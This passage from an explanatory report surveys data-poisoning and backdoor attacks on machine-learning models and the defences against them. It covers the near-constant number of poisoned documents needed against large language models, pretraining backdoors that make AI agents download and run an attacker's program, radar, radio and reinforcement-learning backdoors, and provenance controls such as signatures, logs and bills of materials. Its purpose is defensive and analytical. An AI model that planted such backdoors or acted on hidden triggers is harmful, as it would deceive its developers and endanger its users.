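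If the developers train the whole model, its features keep changing and a collision may not last. The attacker can instead alter pictures to influence how training updates the parameters. Each example pushes the parameters in the direction that would reduce its own loss. The *gradient* gives this direction. Faint changes to many pictures of trucks can make their combined push resemble that of a launcher labelled "truck", though no single picture looks wrong. Cinà and colleagues list clean-label attacks on models trained from scratch that treat the choice of alterations as a two-level problem, in which the attacker must account for how the model will train on the altered data. They warn that optimising poisons this way takes much more computation than adding a trigger.

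### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

In the points example, the white square's −6 has no effect on a tile without a white square, so developers can test the detector on thousands of ordinary tiles without ever using the corrupted part of the calculation. To test that part, they would have to include the trigger, and they don't know what it is.

A backdoor may reduce a model's accuracy on clean data too little for testers to notice. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated this effect for a single artificial neuron that sorts random data into two classes. The attacker adds a trigger to a fraction π of one class and relabels those examples as the other. The change in clean accuracy is proportional to π² instead of π, because any change proportional to π helps one class about as much as it hurts the other. When π is 1 per cent, π² is 0.01 per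 cent. Unless the constant of proportionality is large, a drop of that size would be indistinguishable from the ordinary variation between training runs.

A real detector is far more complicated than one neuron, but the tests on large language models described below gave results consistent with the calculation.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to state the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues did in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They ran the first test of whether poison added during *pretraining*, when a language model learns from huge amounts of web text, still affects the model after the later training that turns it into a chatbot. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters and tried four attacks, meant to make a model produce gibberish, state false beliefs, answer requests it should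 refuse, or reveal its prompt. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data was enough for three of the four attacks to have a measurable effect on the finished chatbot, and 0.001 per cent was enough for the gibberish attack.

Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so we cannot tell from their results whether the effect of poisoning depends on the percentage or the number of poisoned documents. If it depends on the percentage, larger models are safer, because developers train them on more text and an attacker has to supply more poison. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1 per cent is 260 million tokens.

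In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

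The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger, which was a short made-up keyword. To measure this, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the keyword and compared the *perplexity*, or unpredictability, of the text it wrote. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text was visibly degraded.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained roughly 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. In most runs with 500 documents, the backdoor appeared at about the same point in training whatever the model's size, since by then each model had been trained on about the same number of poisoned documents.

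The team then tried a different backdoor, which made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many were in the same *batch*, the group of examples that training uses for a single adjustment of the parameters. The researchers suspect that the number of separate adjustments also matters.

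The researchers also poisoned *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Here the backdoor made an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. Experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo gave similar results.

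Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoors. Souly and colleagues ran a poisoned Pythia model and the original on eight standard benchmarks. The two models' scores differed by at most one percentage point, and the poisoned model did better on some benchmarks.

### What gibberish does not settle

In its account of the study, Anthropic calls the behaviours "low-stakes" and leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining. To test reliably for a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, they would first have had to fine-tune the model for programming.

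Gibberish is also easy to learn. After the trigger, almost any string of unrelated words counts as a success, so the model only has to stop writing sensible text. A backdoor that made a model leave one air base out of an intelligence summary would be much harder to learn, because the model would have to recognise references to the base, omit them and keep the rest fluent and accurate. The German backdoor is harder than gibberish because the output still has to make sense, but it doesn't require the model to judge what a passage is about. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safeguards.

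It is also unclear how much of the effect would survive in a finished product, because the main experiment measured the models straight after pretraining. Souly and colleagues report that their own pretraining attacks did not persist through later training, and that Zhang and colleagues' attack on a model's refusals mostly did not either. Gibberish output did persist in the 2024 experiments, so persistence seems to depend on the behaviour and on how the developers continue training.

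*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring result for *AI agents*, language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, then trained each one on clean data to turn it into an agent. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

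The malicious behaviour survived in the trained models. In one version, the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name. The researchers gave the largest model 32 attempts at each task, and it issued the malicious command at least once on 92.7 per cent of the tasks. The figure was 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. A string of rare symbols was a much less effective trigger, and the figure for the largest model was only 10.5 per cent. The file-path trigger also worked with paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents. At a headquarters, the name of an operation in a folder path could also act as a trigger, and the user would supply it without knowing.

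The effects of the poisoning did not show up in the benchmarks. After pretraining, the poisoned versions of the largest model averaged 58.5 per cent on general tests, and the clean version averaged 58.3 per cent.

A poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent corresponds to about 500,000 documents in this experiment. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, using the rare-symbol trigger, the success rate fell from 20.0 to 1.4 per cent. They trained only one model at each of these poisoning rates, and a poisoning rate between the two gave a success rate of 0.8 per cent, so the small figures are noisy. Even so, ten times the 250 documents used in the 2025 study produced a far weaker backdoor. A more complicated behaviour probably needs more poisoned documents, although the two experiments also differed in their models, triggers and measurements. A success rate of 1.4 per cent might still be enough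 for an attacker, because he can make many attempts on an agent that works all day.

### Whether the number or the percentage matters

*SilentCall* (2026) supports the 2025 finding with 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The backdoor again involved an action by an AI agent, and it counted as installed if the attack success rate reached 90 per cent. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data. Successful installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near the threshold, chance differences between training runs decided whether the backdoor was installed, and the training loss did not indicate the outcome. The amount of clean data varied only from 795 to 3,181 examples, so the experiment provides weaker evidence about dilution than the work of Souly and colleagues, who tested a hundredfold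 range.

*SilentCall* also found a limit to how much data an attacker can poison while keeping the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model began to misbehave without the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues found that clean data strengthened a backdoor in a language model, as well as in the digits case. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone still answered in English. They then mixed in 100,000 lists that a copy without the instruction had written for users with other names or no name. The model trained on this mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the name Michael appeared in a question, and never in the comparison questions that lacked it. A model trained on 20 times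 as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, answered in German at most 4 per cent of the time.

This result depends on both the number and the percentage of poisoned lists. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked when 30 per cent were poisoned and vanished when all of them were. The attack also needed a minimum number of poisoned lists, regardless of how many clean ones there were.

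For general damage, the natural measure of poisoning is still the percentage of data poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share of language models' training data at random, without a backdoor, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage followed the formula Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Both constants grew with model size in their runs, so a larger model did not offer protection here either.

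Clean data may dilute poison mainly when they contradict it, which would explain these findings. In the length example, the correctly labelled 11-metre and 12-metre launchers pulled the boundary back towards 10.5 metres. If the training set had contained twice as many of both, three relabelled launchers would not have moved the boundary, and the attacker would have needed six. Ordinary launchers do not contradict a backdoor this way because none of them has a white square. Adding more of them leaves the false association in place and may even make it sharper, as in the digit experiment.

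The calculation by Seddik and Seddik suggests that adding clean data still weakens a poisoning attack somewhat. In their model, the trigger strength an attacker needs is proportional to π^(−1/4), where π is the poisoned fraction of the training data. If the number of poisoned examples stays the same and the clean data grow tenfold, the trigger has to be about 1.8 times as strong. For a simpler model that cannot learn new features, the exponent is −1/2 and the factor is about 3.2. These results are compatible with an attack needing a nearly constant number of poisoned examples over the range that Souly and colleagues tested, but not with that number staying constant however large the dataset becomes. Seddik and Seddik confirmed their formulas on simple image sets, a setting very different from language models or military detectors.

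The army therefore cannot treat 250 poisoned documents as a safety limit. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, and nobody can convert that count into a number of satellite tiles. For flipped labels, the figure to watch is still the poisoned share of each vehicle type's tiles, because a few dozen tiles may be a majority for a rare launcher variant.

Collecting more clean tiles may not help against backdoors, and checking each delivery separately can mislead. A team might train a trial detector on one contractor's tiles, find nothing wrong with the detector and accept the tiles. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that those tiles could still create a backdoor once the team mixes them with its own.

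## What experiments on military types of data have found

The experiments described so far used handwritten digits, ordinary photographs and web text. Models for radar images or radio signals are trained in much the same way, so poisoning should work on them too. But military sensors often produce noisier data than ordinary cameras, the public datasets are tiny, and an attacker who can't edit the files has to place the trigger where a sensor will record it. Researchers know a fair amount about the effect of noise but very little about triggers that a real sensor must record.

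### Radar images and the MSTAR dataset

*Synthetic aperture radar* (SAR) makes images from radio echoes. A moving aircraft or satellite sends out microwave pulses, records the echoes at successive positions, and combines them into an image much sharper than its antenna could produce from one spot. SAR works at night and through cloud and smoke, but its images look little like photographs. Metal corners appear as bright points, and a grain called *speckle* covers the whole scene. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAIPAS* that people find SAR images hard to interpret, so users depend on software to read them and an attacker has less need to be subtle. A supervisor who would spot a launcher labelled "truck" in a photograph may well miss the same error in a radar image.

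Many studies of vehicle recognition in SAR images use MSTAR, a public dataset from DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Each image is a small square with one vehicle at its centre, such as a tank or an armoured personnel carrier. A common version covers ten types of vehicle, with 2,814 images for training and 2,503 for testing. No type has more than 299 training images, so each is about as scarce as launchers are in the training data for the hypothetical army's detector.

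*Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used MSTAR to test backdoors in *federated learning*, in which several organisations train one model without sharing their data. Each organisation trains a copy on its own images and sends only the parameter changes to a central server, which averages them. Allied armies that won't exchange raw radar images could work this way. In the experiment, the attacker fully controlled some of the ten participants. He could digitally add a small bright pattern to a share of their images and relabel those images as a vehicle of his choice, but he couldn't see the other participants' data.

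The table shows how often the trigger worked at three poison shares, and how accurate the model was on clean images at the highest share. Krum and Lockdown are existing defences, and the last row shows the researchers' own defence.

| Defence | Attack success, 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned | 30% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 95.7% | 97.3% | 85.3% |
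| Krum | 42.1% | 55.7% | 63.0% | 85.1% |
| Lockdown | 10.7% | 16.2% | 22.9% | 86.9% |
| Hou and colleagues | 3.2% | 5.7% | 8.9% | 88.9% |

These shares are percentages of the images held by the participants the attacker controls. If he controls three of ten participants with equal numbers of images and poisons 10 per cent of the images those three hold, he poisons only 3 per cent of all the images.

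Radar noise, or speckle, didn't stop the attack, and it may have hindered the defenders. Krum looks for parameter changes that differ from the rest. According to Hou and colleagues, speckle makes honest participants' changes differ too, so defences like Krum often mistake them for attacks. Under a sustained attack, the success rate against Krum rose from 63 per cent when all participants had a similar mix of vehicles to 77 per cent when their mixes differed most. Allies who watch different regions would probably have very different mixes.

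The attack was not well hidden, because in the undefended runs it lowered the model's clean accuracy from about 95 per cent to between 91 and 85 per cent, a much larger drop than in the experiments on language models. But participants who had never trained the model without the attacker might not know what accuracy to expect. The low figures for the new defence should also be treated with caution, because Hou and colleagues chose the attacks and then picked the settings that gave the lowest attack success rate. An opponent who knew how the defence worked might succeed more often.

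Even without an attack, a model trained on MSTAR may learn the background instead of the vehicle, just as the army's detector might learn sand. Scharf, Trenti and colleagues call this a common pitfall in *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026). Heatmaps in *SRAW-Attack* (2026) show a network focusing more on the surroundings than on the target.

To test how an attacker could exploit this, Scharf and colleagues trained a *tensor network*, a type of model from quantum physics that can be used instead of a neural network, on images of eight vehicle types. It scored 99.05 per cent. They then changed one background pixel in every image to a shade that depended on the vehicle type. A model trained on the altered images scored 99.3 per cent on test images with the same alteration, but 92.68 per cent on the originals. When they instead varied the noise across the whole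 background by vehicle type, the model scored 99.86 per cent on altered images and 82.18 per cent on the originals.

No single labeller could do this, because it means altering every image. A company that supplied all the images could, and a faulty processing program might do it by accident. A customer who held back part of the same delivery for testing would see accuracy rise slightly. Scharf and colleagues found the cause by measuring how much the model relied on each pixel. They present tensor networks as resistant to poisoning, but the fall of 17 percentage points in accuracy undermines that claim. Their results better support the narrower claim that these models are easy to inspect. Some of the researchers work for Tensor AI Solutions or the sensor maker Hensoldt.

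### Triggers that a sensor has to record

Hou and colleagues used a *digital trigger*, meaning that they changed the image after the radar had produced it. An intruder in the army's cloud store could do the same, but an enemy crew needs a *physical trigger*, an object or signal that the sensor records, such as the white square on a launcher's roof.

Unlike a digital trigger, which can be identical in every image, a physical trigger changes with the angle, range and weather. Angle matters a great deal for radar because a metal surface may send a strong echo in one direction and hardly any in another. Lemeire and colleagues studied this problem for evasion attacks. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing angle, but Lemeire's team searched, in simulation, for arrangements of metal reflectors that would work from many angles. With four reflectors and full knowledge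 of the model, they fooled it 69.1 per cent of the time. They also report that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a SAR system and that every evaluation in the field relies on simulation.

A backdoor adds a difficulty, because the model has to recognise the trigger both in the training images and later in the field. But if the poisoned images show the trigger from many angles, the model may learn to respond to it from all of them. Researchers can't find out which effect is larger by only editing image files.

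Some work on digital triggers tries to keep the change to the pixels small, which matters little to an enemy crew. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CMo-IABA*, designed a SAR backdoor that trades off its success rate against the size of that change. They report that it did better than five earlier attacks when tested on MSTAR and a set of ship images. A small change helps somebody who edits files and fears an audit, but a crew that sets out a metal reflector has much less control over how bright it looks.

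### Photographs from above

Some research on overhead photographs concerns tasks other than finding vehicles. The 2022 review *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* describes backdoors in models that assign a whole satellite image to a type of land use, and in models that classify every pixel of a scene. One attack blends a faint second image into the picture, which requires access to the image file.

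A vehicle detector has to find objects as well as name them, so it can fail in more ways than a model that only names them. Researchers have planted backdoors that make a detector miss an object or report one that isn't there, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025). The survey mentions driving, robots and video surveillance as applications. An opponent hiding a launcher would probably prefer the first kind of backdoor, because an analyst may take a second look at something the detector labels a truck but is unlikely to check a field where it reports nothing.

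In satellite images, the main obstacle to a physical trigger may be its small size. If each pixel covers 50 centimetres of ground, a 12-metre launcher is 24 pixels long and a one-metre white square on its roof covers only four pixels. Haze, shadow or the resizing of images before training could make the square blend into the roof. A low-flying drone would record the same square in hundreds of pixels, but from a different angle on each pass. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) criticises earlier attacks on detectors for ignoring physical factors that change how a trigger looks.

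Physical triggers have worked at close range. The 2022 review cites an experiment in which a backdoored model read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a 100 km/h speed limit. A car's camera sees a stop sign from a few metres away and always from roughly the same height, so the result may not carry over to satellite images of vehicles. An army can't assume that the share of poisoned training data or the success rate reported in any of this work would apply to its own detector.

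### Radio signals

A transmitter sends data by varying the strength, phase or frequency of a radio wave, and the scheme it uses is called its *modulation*. Armies need to identify the modulation of unknown signals to jam or deceive the people using them, as *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers* (2023) explains. Neural networks can identify the modulation from the raw signal.

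Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, designed a backdoor whose trigger is a distortion from the transmitter's own amplifier. An amplifier clips the peaks of a signal that is too strong, and the attacker causes slightly more clipping than usual. The attacker poisoned and relabelled 5 per cent of a dataset of 10,000 simulated signals in 11 modulation schemes. After training, the network gave the attacker's chosen label to about 95 per cent of the test signals that carried the trigger. Two earlier attacks, which altered signals after reception, had to poison 12 and 15 per cent of the data to do as well. Accuracy on signals without the trigger stayed within about 2 per cent of an unpoisoned network's, and the attack still worked when the researchers added much more noise.

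Salmi and Bogucka tried three defences, and all of them failed. One tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model, and another disturbs each input at random to see whether its label stays suspiciously constant. The third, which the 2023 study had proposed for this kind of attack, looks for separate clusters in the network's internal activity. They expected a separation score above 0.4 if this defence could tell clean signals from triggered ones, but measured about 0.07. They think the trigger's distortion spreads through the signal and resembles that of a normal amplifier. Defences built to find a patch on a photograph may therefore miss a trigger that looks like an ordinary equipment fault.

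Salmi and Bogucka call the attack physical because the trigger arises before transmission, but they simulated the amplifier and the radio channel. They argue that breaking into a dataset is often impractical, yet their attacker changes labels, which requires access to the dataset or to someone who labels it. When an army records an opponent's transmissions, the opponent controls the signals but not the labels, and so would need a clean-label attack. The earlier clean-label attacks that Salmi and Bogucka cite alter signals that a receiver has already recorded. In *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, Salmi and Bogucka (2026) report a high success rate for a second attack on signals before transmission, this time against several classifiers. This broadens the evidence somewhat, but it is not independent confirmation because the same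 two researchers ran both studies.

### Agents that learn from a sparring partner

A reinforcement learning system, called an *agent*, trains on its own experiences and receives a reward when its actions turn out well. A drone that learns air combat in a simulator gets much of its training data from fighting a practice opponent, which developers may download ready-made.

In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) turned this practice into an attack they call the Supply-Chain Backdoor (SCAB). Four of the five researchers are at the University of Melbourne, and the fifth works for DST Group, the Australian defence department's research arm. The department also paid for part of the work.

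The sparring partner makes only legal moves and has no access to the learner's program, rewards or observations. Occasionally it performs a trigger, which in the main tests meant doing nothing for four steps. If the learner responds the way the attacker wants, the partner starts losing on purpose, so the learner collects extra reward and comes to associate that response with the trigger. Any later opponent who knows the trigger can use it to exploit the learner.

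The abstract reports a peak success rate above 90 per cent with 3 per cent of the data corrupted. The table gives full results at that level of corruption for three Atari games and two learning methods, PPO and DQN. Agents with short memory saw only the last ten frames of the game.

| Game | PPO, short memory | PPO, long memory | DQN, short memory | DQN, long memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 34.4% | 48.0% | 31.4% | 39.0% |
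| Boxing | 35.0% | 91.3% | 33.8% | 86.5% |
| Surround | 67.3% | 83.2% | 53.4% | 84.4% |

Only one of the twelve results is above 90 per cent, and the average is 57 per cent. Long memory made the agent more vulnerable in every case. According to the researchers, this is because the extra reward arrives some time after the response, and an agent that remembers more can connect the two. This is worrying for military uses because an agent needs memory to track an opponent over time.

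The 3 per cent is the chance, at each step of normal play, that the partner begins a trigger. On average, the partner would play normally for about 33 steps, perform the trigger for four and watch the response for four more. It would therefore spend roughly a tenth of its time performing triggers, not counting the periods when it loses on purpose. A developer who limited outside data to 3 per cent of the total would not reproduce the conditions of this experiment.

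The damage depended on how often the later opponent used the trigger. In Boxing, the PPO agent with long memory scored 82.6 against an opponent that never used it. Its score fell to 67.9 when the opponent used it 10 per cent of the time, and to 13.1 at 30 per cent.

Liu and colleagues argue that a developer would struggle to tell poisoned training from normal training, but their results only partly support this. In Pong, a short-memory agent tested without the trigger scored 18.9 after clean training and 15.3 after poisoned training at the 3 per cent setting. In a simple game with continuous movement, which is closer to steering a vehicle, the trigger worked 78 per cent of the time, but the agent's ordinary score dropped from −24.4 to −42.7. A developer who trained a second agent against a trusted partner would probably notice gaps like these. But at the 1 per cent setting in Pong, the ordinary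 score barely changed and the trigger still worked a third of the time.

As a defence, Liu and colleagues trained a poisoned Surround agent for 128,000 further steps against normal players, but this cut the attack's success rate only from 83.2 to 69.5 per cent. Inspecting the sparring partner may be more promising. The researchers acknowledge that it has to count its rewards and switch between behaviours, which takes slightly more than an ordinary neural network. A developer who accepted only a standard network, with no extra program around it, should be able to block the attack in its present form. The researchers suggest that future work look at removing or concealing the counting and switching.

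A SCAB trigger is a behaviour, so an enemy pilot could perform it without marking anything or touching a file. However, the agents in these games had a clear view of every move. A real aircraft would have to recognise the manoeuvre from a distance through its own sensors. An opponent might also fly the same way by chance.

### What small public datasets leave unproved

MSTAR doesn't test whether a system can find a vehicle in a large scene, because every image already has one at its centre. A trigger that makes a system give a vehicle the wrong name might not affect whether a detector finds it. Scharf and colleagues also split their images at random, so the test images came from the same collection as the training images. The 99 per cent they measured is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in another country or season. An attack success rate measured on MSTAR has the same weakness, since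 a trigger learned against one kind of background may fail against another.

The dataset is also too small to show whether the number or the percentage of poisoned examples matters more. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data a hundredfold. Doing the same here would mean comparing training on all 2,814 radar images with training on only 28, fewer than three per vehicle type.

Researchers without a security clearance can't test classified models, so they must guess what a real opponent would know. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) warns that results can mislead if they assume an attacker has the model or real radar images when an army protects both. It instead studies an opponent who simulates radar images of his own vehicles. The paper is about evasion, but its warning applies equally to an outsider who designs poison on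 a substitute model. It applies much less to a labeller, who already handles the real images and needs only to add a mark and change a label.

Classified models may be harder to poison than these public ones, for example if they compare several sensors, or easier if the army has even fewer images of the vehicles it cares about. To find out, an army could put a physical trigger on some of its own vehicles and record them with the real sensor from many angles, at many ranges and in different weather. It would add a few of those images to the training set with false labels, train one detector with them and one without, and test both on images from other days and places. An army has the vehicles and sensors that most universities lack for such an experiment, but it would have good reasons to keep the results secret.

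## Recording where data came from and detecting alteration

Altering files the army already holds is the easiest kind of attack to expose, because the army can compare each file with an earlier record. *Provenance* is the record of where data came from, who handled it and what they changed. The record is useful only if an intruder can't edit it without being noticed, so developers protect it with cryptography.

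### Hashes, signatures and logs

A *cryptographic hash* is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common standard, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code. Changing one pixel of a tile changes about half the bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches an existing code. An engineer who recorded a tile's hash in March can compute it again in June and compare the two to find out whether the file has changed.

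Some hashes are too weak to detect alteration reliably. Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, complain that training data rarely come with more than an MD5 hash on a website. Researchers showed in 2004 that they could make two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a dishonest supplier could show an inspector one file and deliver the other.

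A hash doesn't show who computed it. If an intruder replaces both a tile and its recorded hash, the new tile will pass the check. A *digital signature* shows who vouched for the file. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that he keeps secret and a public key that he gives out. His software combines the file's hash with the private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. A *certificate authority*, an organisation that both sides trust, confirms who owns the public key.

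An intruder could still delete signed files or put back an older version with a valid signature. An *append-only log* shows whether anyone has rewritten the history. Each new entry is hashed together with the code from the entry before it:

> hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

H is the hash calculation and hₙ is the code after entry n. If an administrator edits entry 40 of 900, h₄₀ and every later code change. The administrator could recompute them all, so someone outside the administrator's control has to keep a copy of the latest code. Stokes and colleagues use a *distributed ledger*, a log that several computers maintain together.

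### One batch of images, from drone to training run

Suppose one of the army's drones photographs 400 stretches of road in a morning. The table shows who could sign what as the images move towards the detector. It follows the scheme of Stokes and colleagues, in which a signed file called a *manifest* contains the hashes and a description of the data.

| Transfer | Who signs | What the signature covers |
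|---|---|---|
| Camera to ground station | The camera, with a key in a protected chip | Each image's hash, time and position |
| Ground station to tile store | The engineer who cuts up the images | Each tile's hash, the hash of its source image, the position of the cut and the software version |
| Tile store to contractor and back | Each labeller | The tile's hash and its label, together |
| Contractor to training set | The officer who accepts the delivery | The full list of tiles and labels |
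| Training set to finished model | The developer who runs the training | Hashes of the training set, the software and the model |

Every manifest also goes into the log, and the army copies the log's latest code to a separate network each night.

Six weeks later, an intruder uses a stolen password to relabel 30 launchers as trucks in the cloud store. Before the next training run, a program recomputes the hashes and finds 30 that don't match. It would have missed the change if the hashes had covered only the pictures and not their labels. If the intruder also changes the recorded hashes, the signature check fails because he can't sign the new hashes without the labellers' private keys. If he deletes the 30 tiles and their manifests, the log still lists them. The NSA tells developers to abort the training run and audit the whole database if it fails its check.

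The method of Stokes and colleagues lets developers verify the data once before training or continuously while the training program reads it. If developers check only once, an intruder could change tiles during the training run, which may last for days. The army can prevent this by training from a locked copy.

### Legitimate changes, moving files and stolen keys

Cropping a tile changes its hash, just as an attack would. The NSA advises storing every lasting change, such as a crop or a resize, as a new entry that describes the change and is signed by the person who made it. The army can also check a crop by repeating it on the original image. If the software always works the same way, the result should have the same hash as the stored crop. This method doesn't work for labels. When an analyst changes "truck" to "launcher", the log shows who made the change and when, but another person has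 to look at the tile to judge whether the new label is right.

When a dataset is distributed as a list of web addresses, the pictures at those addresses can change after the curators see them. The NSA wants curators to publish a hash of each picture and users to discard any download that doesn't match. This also discards harmless pictures that a website has recompressed. Hashes don't help with pages that were already poisoned when the curators hashed them, or with data that a developer crawls directly from the web, because there is no earlier version to compare. For crawled data, the NSA suggests trusting a picture and caption only if they appear together on many websites. That might work for photographs of famous buildings, but a genuine picture of a rare launcher may appear on only one website.

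Moving files between classification levels causes a different problem, because transfer systems often rebuild each file to remove hidden code, and the rebuilt file has a new hash. The log may also be too secret to move with the file, since it shows where a drone was and when. The transfer system can check the old signature, record both hashes on the more secret network and sign the new file. Users on the other network then have to trust the transfer system, because they can't check anything that happened before the transfer. Labels may not be able to move at all. The NSA says the output of an AI system should generally have the same classification as its input, so a label that a detector suggested for a secret image would be secret too.

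Anyone who steals a signing key can sign whatever they like. Stokes and colleagues don't address this problem because their scheme assumes that the certificate authorities and the computers running it are secure. Armies can't assume that, since an opponent who shoots down a drone may recover the key from its camera. Giving each drone its own key limits the damage to one camera, and the army can then cancel that key. Images logged before the drone was lost are still trustworthy, and a forgery backdated to last month can be detected because the log has no entry for it from that month. However, if nobody notices the theft, new forgeries can still enter the log as they arrive.

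The NSA also recommends *quantum-resistant* signatures, which should remain secure even if someone builds a quantum computer that can work out private keys from public ones. This makes sense for an army that may use the same tiles for decades.

### What the NSA and its partners recommend

The information sheet of May 2025 brings most of this advice together. Its intended readers include American defence contractors and the owners of national security systems. It begins with ten general practices. The four most relevant to tampering are using authoritative sources and logging the data's path, checking hashes in storage and transit, signing originals and revisions, and processing data in isolated, trusted computing environments. The other six are mostly ordinary information security: access controls, encryption, approved storage devices, privacy techniques, secure deletion and regular risk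 assessments.

The sheet then covers three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. For the supply chain, it tells organisations to inspect a dataset before accepting it, sign it on arrival and keep it in an append-only signed database. It also advises them to consider requiring suppliers to certify that they know of nothing compromised in their data.

For maliciously modified data, it recommends looking for statistical anomalies before every training run, checking that descriptions of the data are complete, and comparing the answers of several models. It also suggests adding clean data until the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. That can work against mislabelled launchers, but it is doubtful advice against backdoors, because extra clean data did little to weaken them in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

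The sheet's rule of thumb is that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. An opponent could evade this rule by planting a backdoor, or by staging a few misleading scenes before each retraining so that the detector gets worse slowly. The first snow of winter may also cut a detector's accuracy overnight without any attack. The rule may help a team decide what to investigate first, but it can't rule out poisoning.

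The sheet offers guidance, but it calls filtering training data for large general-purpose models "a best-effort endeavor" and says that prescribing exact methods is currently impractical.

### Bills of materials and content credentials

In 2021 ETSI found no legal, policy or standards framework written specifically for the security of data supply chains. Governments have since borrowed the *bill of materials*, a list of a product's components, from ordinary software. When someone finds a flaw in a component, customers can search their lists to see which products contain it. A bill of materials for AI also lists datasets and models.

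The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set out the minimum contents of such a list in May 2026, following a more general paper in June 2025. Redwerk's *AIBOM Fields Explained*, a software company's guide, counts ten entries for each dataset:

- name, description, content and identifier
- hash and provenance
- statistical properties and sensitivity
- dependence on other datasets
- licence

If the satellite company admits in June that intruders were in its systems in March, the army can use these entries to find every detector trained on the March images. Redwerk warns that companies can't record provenance they never tracked, so this works only if someone kept track of the images at the time. A bill of materials also depends on the supplier's honesty, and even an honest supplier can't list an intrusion it doesn't know about.

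The new entries supplement ordinary software bills of materials, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's summary. ANSSI, France's cyber agency, expects the entries to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). CyberScoop, a news site, reports that they are voluntary. A defence ministry can still make them compulsory for its suppliers by writing them into contracts.

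*Content credentials* are signed data attached to a media file that record who made an image, with what equipment, and how it was later edited. The technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which combined two earlier projects against fake media, both described by Stokes and colleagues. The Content Authenticity Initiative tracked an image from a secure chip in the camera through editing, and Project Origin, an alliance of the BBC, CBC, Microsoft and the New York Times, protected it from publication to the viewer's screen. The camera's signature on the drone images works on the same principle. Software can strip credentials from a file, so an image without them isn't necessarily fake, and the NSA sheet points out that having them doesn't guarantee an image is true.

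Defence bodies recommend both tools, but there is little public evidence that they use them for training data. The NSA, which is part of the US defence department, advises organisations to use content credentials, and the Australian Signals Directorate tells them to require bills of materials for AI. The directorate also says that methods for tracking every change to a dataset, such as content credentials, are still "in development". Neither agency points to a military training set that has content credentials. *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, finds that discussion of AI bills of materials has sped up among government agencies and standards bodies. That is not evidence that they have adopted them. Armed forces may be using such records on classified networks.

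### Poison with a valid signature

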